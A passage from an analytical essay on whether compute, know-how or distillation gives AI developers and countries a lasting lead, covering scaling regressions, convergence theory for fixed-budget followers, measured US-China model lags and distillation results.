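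Morningstar's argument is only partly about know-how. Two of the four cost advantages it lists for the leading developers, custom chips and discounts on very large purchases of compute, come from compute. Morningstar also concedes that its forecast would be in doubt if American businesses widely adopted open-weight models.

### What 809 models show about compute and know-how

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from compute. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had the compute used in training and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They fitted this equation:

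log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect.

The log-odds of a score *y* are ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)), a scale that accounts for gains being harder when a score is already near 100%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The researchers convert the other effects into multiples of compute in the same way. If a developer's models have log-odds 0.79 higher than expected from their compute, its methods have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

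The last column of the table shows how much each component contributed to the rise in the top score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first year of the data to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end.

| Component | What it measures | Estimated size | Contribution to the rise in the top score (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations in the training run | Grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier | +2.9 |
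| Shared progress | Gains over time common to all developers | Worth 7.5 times the compute | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | A developer's usual efficiency, compared with small developers | Up to 61 times | +0.3 |
| Model effect | Whatever else makes one model better than another | 41 times between the 90th and 10th percentiles, within the same developer | −1.3 |

Llama 2 scored 30% after a correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5 scored 85%. Compute alone would have raised the score even more, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's models usually did. Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much of each top model's performance came from compute. The share rose from 77% to 88%, which they summarise as 80 to 90%. They conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

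This is strong evidence about what moved the frontier, but weaker evidence about who leads at a given moment, because the leading developers have similar amounts of compute. OpenAI estimated that it had about 1.4 times Anthropic's capacity in 2025. If its training runs were also 1.4 times as large, the equation would give it an advantage of less than two percentage points on a test where Anthropic scored 80%. With the same compute, a model at the 90th percentile for efficiency would score 78%, compared with 50% for one at the 10th. Know-how could therefore easily decide which of two companies with similar compute has the better model. But a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need methods ten times as efficient to match the rival's model.

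Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the effect of compute also depends on which models they include. Among the 61 largest models from ten major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase would account for 1.7 points of the 2.5-point gap in log-odds between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but it would leave more of the gap to be explained by know-how.

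Know-how made its biggest difference in small models. Over the period, the smallest amount of compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. For the major developers, shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the drop. Know-how can therefore make up for part of a shortage in serving capacity.

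The 61-fold figure compares Microsoft with small developers, so it is little help in judging the race between the leading developers. DeepSeek's advantage over the same group was only 2.3-fold. The estimated advantages are roughly 10-fold for OpenAI, 9-fold for Anthropic and 13-fold for xAI, but none of the three is statistically significant. For OpenAI, the margin of error runs from about a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to several hundred times that efficiency. The regression therefore can't show whether the companies at the centre of the argument have better methods than anyone else, or whether xAI's methods are worse than Anthropic's.

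Developers may not be able to rely on the know-how they have. Efficiency varies 41-fold among models from the same companies, which is more than most of the differences between companies. Some of this variation reflects deliberate specialization, and some is probably error in the data. But if much of it comes from experiments that happened to work, a company that makes one very efficient model can't count on the next one being as good.

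The developers of 16 models, including the most important closed ones, don't publish their training compute, so the researchers used a website's estimates. Excluding those models leaves DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period, and compute still contributes about twice as much as shared progress to the improvement since Llama 2. On a separate mathematics test, compute's share of frontier performance was lower, at 73 to 75%, and efficiency differed even more between models.

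The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had, their estimate of how much frontier progress depends on training compute fell, although compute remained the largest factor. The main estimate may therefore fit an earlier way of improving models more closely than it fits the competition in 2026.

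Another difficulty is that some apparent know-how may be compute used elsewhere. The developer effect includes any benefit from distillation, which can make a small model look very efficient because the regression excludes the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. The regression also excludes the compute used in experiments that led to a better method.

### The compute needed to find better methods

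Epoch AI estimates that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Anthropic argues that more chips lead to better methods, but how much they help depends on how large those experiments need to be.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that went into two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how many operations the experiments in the original paper used and how powerful the hardware was.

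Many of the innovations needed very little computing power. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips from before the AI boom. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and researchers could show that they worked without training a model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for short tests. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2 in 2019, could have developed about half of the innovations. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

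The compute needed for each innovation is growing, though. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations behind each one has increased about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the power of the hardware has roughly doubled each year. Both have grown faster than the computing power that a dollar buys, so research has become more expensive. A developer whose compute grows more slowly than 2.5-fold a year will be able to run fewer such experiments over time.

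If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, which would take those chips roughly a month at realistic speeds. A developer with about 17,000 H100-equivalents, a hundredth of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, could run several experiments of this size at once, but OpenAI could run a hundred times as many. On these figures, a shortage of chips limits the number of ideas a developer can test more than the range of ideas it can choose from.

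Barnett's figures probably understate the advantage of having more chips. He counts the experiments in published papers, so he misses failures and much of the later work that showed a method still helped in larger models. He also leaves out everything that closed developers kept secret and all the work on later stages of training. But his figures measure the compute used in successful papers, and researchers with less compute might have reached the same results with smaller experiments.

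An innovation that takes little compute to find can still be worth much more to a developer with many chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) separates methods that help models of any size from those that mainly help large ones. Josephson's team tested several methods on a small language model and measured how much compute each saved. Together, three methods that work at any size reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, gave no benefit in training the small model, although it has become important in large ones.

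Josephson estimates from earlier research that the transformer and related methods are worth a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. He thinks methods that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the gains from better algorithms so far. That estimate is based on very few cases, since nearly all the scale-dependent advances his team found were the transformer and its derivatives. The team also relied partly on the literature to decide which methods depend on scale, and didn't train models of several sizes to check.

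Tom Davidson, a critic Josephson quotes, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that what leading developers call a small experiment may now use hundreds of H100s, which most independent researchers can't get. Compute therefore helps with discovery, but these experiments need much less of it than a frontier training run, and a company such as DeepSeek has enough. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson says the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

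Barnett and Josephson disagree about export controls, partly because they look at different stages of innovation. Barnett counts the compute that inventors used, whereas Josephson emphasises the scale at which an invention brings benefits. The transformer fits both accounts, because eight chips were enough to invent it and its largest benefits came later, in models that needed thousands. A developer with few chips can make such a discovery and then gain less from it than a competitor that hears of it and has more chips. But the competitor also has to recognise the discovery's value. Although Google had the transformer first and had plenty of chips, ChatGPT still took it by surprise.

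## The case that neither advantage lasts

A lead in chips or know-how is worth less if rivals' models end up nearly as good. MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that they will in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), where "meek" models are those trained or run on a small budget. They expect extra compute to bring ever smaller improvements, so a developer whose spending grows exponentially will eventually have little advantage over one whose spending never grows.

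### How a fixed budget could catch up

Gundlach and colleagues measure a model by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. Loss falls as training compute rises, roughly according to

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀.

C is effective compute. L₀ is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs, and α, the scaling exponent, determines how fast returns diminish. If α is 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible error, which is the part above L₀.

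Suppose two developers start with the same compute. The follower spends the same amount every year, though its effective compute still grows because chips and algorithms improve. The leader benefits from the same improvements and also spends more each year. After *t* years, the follower's loss exceeds the leader's by

gap(t) = A × [(gₐgₕ)ᵗC₀]^(−α) − A × [(gₐgₕgᵢ)ᵗC₀]^(−α).

- C₀ is the effective compute that both developers start with.
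- gₐ is the yearly growth factor from better algorithms and data, which both share.
- gₕ is the yearly growth factor in computation per dollar, which both share.
- gᵢ is the yearly growth factor of the leader's spending.

A and α have the same meaning as before, and L₀ cancels out.

Suppose α is 0.15, the shared improvements multiply effective compute by 4 a year (gₐgₕ = 4), and the leader's spending triples every year (gᵢ = 3). The follower's effective compute then grows fourfold a year and the leader's twelvefold. The table gives errors as a percentage of the initial reducible error.

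| Year | Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap in error | Gap in powers of ten of compute | Years until the follower reaches the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 81 | 69 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 | 47 | 48 | 27 | 21 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.6 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 15.8 |

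The gap in error peaks after about 3.5 years and then shrinks, because the leader has little error left to remove and the follower still has plenty. In general the peak comes at

t = ln[ln(gₐgₕgᵢ) ÷ ln(gₐgₕ)] ÷ (α × ln gᵢ).

This formula does not include the starting budget, but its result depends heavily on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues use 0.155, which means the frontier's advantage over a GPT-2-sized budget peaks in the early to mid-2020s. With an older estimate of 0.057, the advantage takes about ten years from the start to peak.

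People who only run models may catch up sooner than people who train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget runs a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Training a model nine times larger normally takes about 81 times the compute, so users can soon run the best model available, provided that its developer sells access or publishes the weights.

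The evidence Gundlach and colleagues had in 2025 was mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the test of academic subjects that Mertens and colleagues also used, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (word fragments) were rapidly catching up with the best models at any price. But that gap had been largest in 2023 and 2024, which did not fit the path their theory predicts for training. When they compared models by size, the gap looked constant or was growing. This fit the theory better, since it predicts a peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters.

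Their theory also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn from artificial data or by trial and error on tasks. Developers now rely on both methods for their best models, so the exponent for predicting text may be a poor guide to how quickly returns diminish today.

### Meek and mighty metrics

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute makes a model better by the same amount. Performance is then linear in the logarithm of compute, and the gap between the two developers in the example is

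log₁₀(12ᵗC₀) − log₁₀(4ᵗC₀) = t × log₁₀3 ≈ 0.48t.

It grows by the same amount every year indefinitely. The follower also falls further behind in time. In year 10, it needs almost eight more years to reach the leader's current level, even though its disadvantage in error has halved from its peak.

The original three researchers and two co-authors have since corrected the claim that capabilities converge. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the answer depends on how one measures performance. They treat a metric as a function P(C) that is differentiable and never falls as effective compute rises. Such a metric is *meek* if, for every pair of yearly growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting amount C₀ > 0,

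lim (t → ∞) [P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)] = 0.

The gap eventually vanishes no matter how much faster the leader's compute grows. On any other metric of this kind, called a *mighty* metric, the gap may widen forever, as in the logarithmic example, or settle at a constant size.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that every metric with an upper bound is meek, because both developers' scores keep rising towards the same limit and the difference between them must go to zero. This includes any test scored from 0 to 100, whatever it tests.

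A metric without an upper bound can be meek too, but only if it grows extraordinarily slowly. As long as its slope against log log C eventually moves in only one direction, it is meek if and only if

lim (C → ∞) P(C) ÷ log log C = 0.

This condition is strict. Raising compute from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations adds only 0.69 to log log C (in natural logarithms), yet even a metric equal to log log C fails. In the worked example, the gap on that metric would settle at ln(ln 12 ÷ ln 4), or about 0.58.

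Fogelson and colleagues show that the same metrics are still meek if compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, though convergence then takes longer.

Often the same ability has both a meek and a mighty metric. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so the most the agent can offer is 100% accuracy. The other wants to hand over the longest job possible, which has no upper limit. If every step of a job must succeed and each fails independently with probability ε, the number of steps *n* that an agent can complete with probability *q* is

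n = log q ÷ log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q ÷ ε.

Suppose the follower's agent fails on 1% of steps and the leader's on 0.1%. On a ten-step task they succeed 90.4% and 99.0% of the time, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. If succeeding half the time is good enough, they can handle jobs of about 69 and 693 steps. If the follower then cuts its failure rate tenfold and the leader cuts its own a hundredfold, the gap on the ten-step task falls to about 1 point, but the job lengths rise to about 693 and 69,000 steps. An engineer who uses the agents for ten-step tasks would hardly notice which one she had, while an engineer with long jobs could give the leader's agent jobs a hundred times longer.

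In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, whether a compute lead lasts also depends on the measure. Scores on their test cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between two developers' scores shrinks as both approach that limit. The log-odds of a score rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so a developer with ten times a rival's compute keeps the same lead in log-odds. A small gap between two developers' scores on an easy test is therefore poor evidence that the developers are close.

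### Which metric fits dangerous capabilities and safety research

Most of the harm from some dangerous capabilities becomes possible once a model crosses a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues cite reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A model that does either reliably is dangerous even if a better one exists. If chips and algorithms keep improving for everyone, developers with small budgets will eventually cross the same threshold, and a leader in chips or know-how can only delay them.

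Other dangers have no obvious upper limit. An attacker that can run more copies of a model can hit more targets at once, and a cyberattack's success depends on whether the defender has better AI. Fogelson and colleagues exclude direct contests from their framework because the result depends on both sides' abilities, and the better model may keep winning even as both approach 100% on a test.

Safety research includes both bounded and open-ended work. Checking whether a model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests is bounded, and a cheap model may one day do it as well as an expensive one. Finishing a long research project without help is more open-ended. Safety research also gets harder as models improve. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a framework from Carlsmith in which development is safe only while researchers know how to handle more capable systems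 than developers have built. A cheap AI researcher that can handle older systems may be too weak to find the flaws in newer ones.

Expected harm can grow even as models misbehave less often. Fogelson and colleagues define expected harm after t years as H = ε × rᵗ, where ε is how often a model misbehaves and r is the factor by which the harm per incident grows each year. If the rate of misbehaviour halves every year while the harm per incident triples, expected harm still grows by 50% a year.

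A temporary lead could still help with safety. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which only a few developers have a capability and can design safeguards before it spreads. In the worked example, the leader reaches a given level in year 5 and the follower reaches it in year 9. If the leader's spending grew sixfold a year instead of threefold, the leader would reach that level in 3.9 years, and the window would lengthen from four years to about five. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that faster investment by a safe organisation might therefore improve safety. But the leader would also have about a year less to prepare for its own new system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from the systems at each level before more capable ones replace them.

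Even if developers' models converged, some developers could still run more automated safety researchers than others. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when one developer uses a growing inference budget to do more tasks, which is the advantage Heim expects the United States to have.

### Whether convergence would come soon enough

A theorem about the limit does not say how long the wait will be. To illustrate it, Fogelson and colleagues used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, judged by the time a person would need. They compared the frontier with an imaginary developer whose budget stays fixed from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Their published constants imply these gaps in success rates:

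| Length of task | Largest gap | When | Gap falls below 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 34 points | Late 2026 | Around the start of 2032 |
| 4 hours | 47 points | Around the start of 2028 | 2034 |

By the time the gap on one-hour tasks falls below 5 points, frontier models would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person more than 3,000 hours. The fixed-budget developer's models would have the same chance on tasks that take about 30 hours.

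Fogelson and colleagues call these figures stylised and don't offer them as forecasts. The calculation assumes the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found faster growth since 2024, which would make convergence come sooner. Even so, convergence on short tasks could come too late to affect a race that AI Futures expects to be decided in 2027 and 2028. Convergence matters more to people who expect the decisive advances in the 2030s or later.

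Followers will take longer to catch up if leaders keep their methods secret. If the follower in the worked example improves only twofold a year instead of fourfold, while the leader still improves twelvefold, the largest gap in error rises from 21% of the starting error to 44%. The time the gap takes to shrink to 10% rises from 10 years to 22. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could delay convergence, though the limit is the same as long as followers get some of the improvements.

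The leader's spending cannot triple forever. If a developer spent $100 million on training this year and tripled that every year, within about 13 years it would be spending more than today's world economy produces in a year. Once its spending stops growing, its lead in compute stops widening, even on a logarithmic scale. Fogelson and colleagues say that the leader's growth depends on revenue, so a strong result on a metric helps it only if customers pay for the improvement.

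Most serious rivals do not have fixed budgets. If the follower's spending grows as fast as the leader's, the gap in error shrinks from the start, while the lag and the logarithmic gap stay the same. The convergence argument therefore helps us judge whether small developers will eventually have powerful AI. It is much less useful for judging whether Anthropic can catch OpenAI or China can catch the United States, especially since real followers also copy leaders.

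### The durable-lead assumption

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) doubts that national leads last, for reasons that do not depend on scaling laws. He criticises the view that governments should give up AI safety rules to win a race. Giving up those rules makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase. People who expect such a lead, he writes, point to the cost of data centers, export controls on chips, and the difficulty customers have in leaving an established platform.

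Abiri replies that the American lead shrank despite all three. The top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On the academic test MMLU, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Over the same period the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power, and its AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, published models and researchers who change jobs. The price of running a model of a given quality, for example, fell 280-fold in under two years.

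The distinction between meek and mighty metrics weakens this evidence. MMLU has a maximum score, and leading models from both countries were approaching it by the end of 2024, so the gap in scores would have closed even if the American models were still improving faster. The Arena result is better evidence because users compare the models directly, but many users ask questions that either model can answer. In 2026, CAISI still put the gap between the two countries at roughly eight months.

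Abiri is right that such a lead is short, but a country can stay slightly ahead for years. He accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it were decisive, for instance if it allowed a breakthrough in defence. The disagreement is then about what a country can do with a lead of a few months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead of a few months would give anyone a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. An AI system that could dominate rivals with today's models might fail against rivals only one step behind it. A leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and they think it would struggle to get there. Followers can learn from its models' outputs, spies can steal the weights, and a frightened government could sabotage or bomb its data centers. Of these, only an attack on the data centers would take away the leader's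 advantage in chips.

The usual reply is that AI could start to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes huge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this might happen, but argue that such rapid progress would make it more likely that nobody controls the result. Their argument is a good reason not to want such a race, but it doesn't show that the lead would be small.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that "any software-based advantage is temporary". He puts the gap between the United States and China at two to three months, well below CAISI's estimate, but gives no source for the figure. He also notes that four of the six most used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in April 2026 were Chinese, at about a tenth of the price of leading American models. Their popularity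 at that price shows that many customers don't need the best model, but it doesn't show that the Chinese models are as good as the American ones.

Graylin expects that when good models are cheap, the advantage will go to whoever deploys them best across an economy. This is close to Heim's view, except that Graylin thinks China is ahead in deployment.

### Models as a commodity

A developer can have an excellent model and still earn too little from it to stay ahead. In *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling access to models will become a low-profit business like air travel. They rely on the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics. If two companies sell the same product and it costs each $1 to serve a million tokens, neither can charge $3 for long, because the other can take all its customers by charging $2.90. They undercut each other until the price is close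 to $1, which leaves nothing to pay for training the model or building the data centers.

Narayanan and Kapur think AI fits these conditions unusually well. Several companies have similar costs and sell models of similar quality, and customers can switch between them easily. Higher sales would not make up for thin margins. At a net margin of 5%, the industry would need yearly revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years. The upper revenue figure is a quarter of the world economy. Railways, electricity and telecommunications followed a similar pattern, with most of the gains going to the businesses that used them.

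Narayanan and Kapur expect the prediction to hold in a mature industry, once better models stop arriving so quickly. Until then, a developer can charge more for a model that its rivals have not matched. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute costs, which would not happen if identical products were competing on price. The paradox also requires each company to have enough chips to serve any customer who switches. Anthropic plainly did not have enough in 2026, when it was rationing its own subscribers' usage. Narayanan and Kapur regard the shortage as temporary, but while it lasts, a company with spare capacity to serve customers has some power over prices.

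Narayanan and Kapur still expect AI companies to survive, by selling products and services that are harder to replace than a model. For example, an AI agent that has worked with every team in a company would accumulate knowledge that the company could not easily move to another provider's agent. If they are right, a lasting commercial lead could come from having customers who find it too hard to leave, even if all the models are equally good. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to compete for those customers with Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to office software that companies already pay for.

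## How quickly models and know-how reach competitors

By the lag formula, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 20 months behind, but some are much closer. They catch up with the help of published papers, the leader's former employees, the outputs of its models and possibly theft.

### The measured lags

Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models by taking the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and finding when the best American model was last at that level. It treats scores within one point on its capability index as equal. The gap averaged seven months up to December 2025. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

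A similar calculation by Epoch AI puts open-weight models only four months behind closed ones between January and May 2026. The previous edition, which went up to October 2025, found a lag of three months. This lag is shorter than the Chinese one, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, partly because of how Epoch AI treats ties. To allow for error, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results and counts as level any open-weight model that beats the closed model in just 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag rises from four months to six. Six months also fits the gap in scores better. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

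The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated two lags for Moonshot's Kimi K3 at its July release. On Epoch AI's index, K3's preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March. On an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, K3 was less than two months behind. Coding problems and tasks for AI agents, both strengths of K3, make up 58% of that index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

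Both figures are for K3 on its release day, when a follower's lag is shortest. By September, newer American models had pushed K3 from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Two government bodies have made their own comparisons. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The most recent figures are in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026.

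| Comparison | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American, Epoch AI's index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed, same index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed, same index | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | 2026 | 8 | CAISI, in The Decoder |
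| Chinese open-weight models behind closed, AISI's study | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 for most of 2025) | AISI, in NDTV |
| Kimi K3 behind American models, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 behind American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 behind Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware |

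Most of these lags are between four and eight months, but the sources disagree on whether the gap is growing. AISI found it shrinking, CAISI found it growing, and Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag rose by a month. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could now reach nine months, because the US government has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to distill.

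Percentage gaps are less informative. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test in September, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. LiveBench has a maximum score, so a small gap near the top means little. In late November the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 28%, with the best Chinese model scoring 47 and the best American one 65.

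### What the lags leave out

Benchmarks mostly cover models that developers have released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners got the model on 7 April, and the public got its relative Fable 5 only in June. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161 and projects that Chinese models will reach it around March 2027, which would be a lag of 11 months from the April release, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. K3's lag of about five months is shorter because it is measured back to when American models were last at K3's level, while the 11 months are measured forward from a new American model to the first Chinese model that will match it. After the leader makes a large jump, the forward lag is longer, and it can't be measured until the follower catches up.

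Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, so it thinks its own estimate of the lag is probably too short. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in CAISI's private tests it performed closer to GPT-5, which is six or seven months older than those two. The Decoder points out that CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. Moonshot has a stake too, and it chose the 35 benchmarks it published for K3, none of which tested cyber skills, biology or chemistry.

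An average lag can hide a larger gap in a skill that matters more. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was well behind in cybersecurity, software development and abstract reasoning. A country two months behind in mathematics and ten months behind in cyber skills would have an average lag of six months, a figure that would badly mislead anyone planning its network defences.

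### Publication, hiring and re-creation

A published method is free to every developer from the day it appears, but using it still takes data, chips and a new training run. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, Heim says the leading American developers no longer published detailed designs, but people could still learn them by going to "the right parties in San Francisco". He calls this the worst of both worlds, because American researchers outside these companies can no longer read about the methods, while spies can still steal them.

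A new employee also brings unwritten skill. In the same interview, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, asks whether better algorithms are like recipes that anyone can follow. Heim points to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Someone who stole its blueprints still couldn't build the machines, because its technicians learn much of their work by doing it. He suspects that unwritten skill protects AI developers less, because their field is so young.

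Hiring also favours the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers leave rich developers for poorer ones, but many move in the other direction.

Even without papers or new staff, a follower learns from a rival's success that the thing can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

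The follower still has to find out which method works and then train a model with it. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what leaders have learned. Epoch AI therefore doubts that imitation can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Leaders also copy followers, which is easy when the followers publish their weights and methods.

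### What distillation can and can't do

Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, because only followers have a stronger model to learn from. A follower sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the rest. Strictly, distillation means training on the probability that the stronger model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model don't normally reveal all of these probabilities, so competitors train on the text instead. They can also use the stronger model to grade their own model's answers.

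DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI compares. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
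| Distilled | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are the numbers in the weights that a model uses for each word. R1 has many more in total.)

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's ability on MATH but does little better on GPQA than guessing, which would score 25%. The MATH result alone would overstate how much of a leading model's ability distillation can transfer to a model small enough to run on a phone.

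R1 can be distilled with only about 4 billion tokens of data. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model once on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1. But DeepSeek started from models that Alibaba had already trained, so the smaller figure covers only the last stage of training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built on the same 32-billion-parameter base, took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total, almost as many as R1.

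To judge the overall saving, Epoch AI asks how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a distilled one. On GPQA the distilled models need several times less, and on MATH they need less by a factor of a hundred or more. A result that varies so much from test to test is a poor basis for a general estimate, so Epoch AI also looks at models that do well on many tests:

- Olmo 3, an open-weight model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Other improvements contributed, so this is an upper limit on what distillation achieved there.
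- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. Users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold but not tenfold, though it calls this guess weak. If that is right, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would narrow the gap but not close it.

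Followers may save less by imitating leading models as those models improve. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 400*, describes research which found that a model can become too capable for a weaker one to imitate well, after which further improvements in the stronger model no longer help the weaker one. A follower could respond by training a larger model, but that would require more chips.

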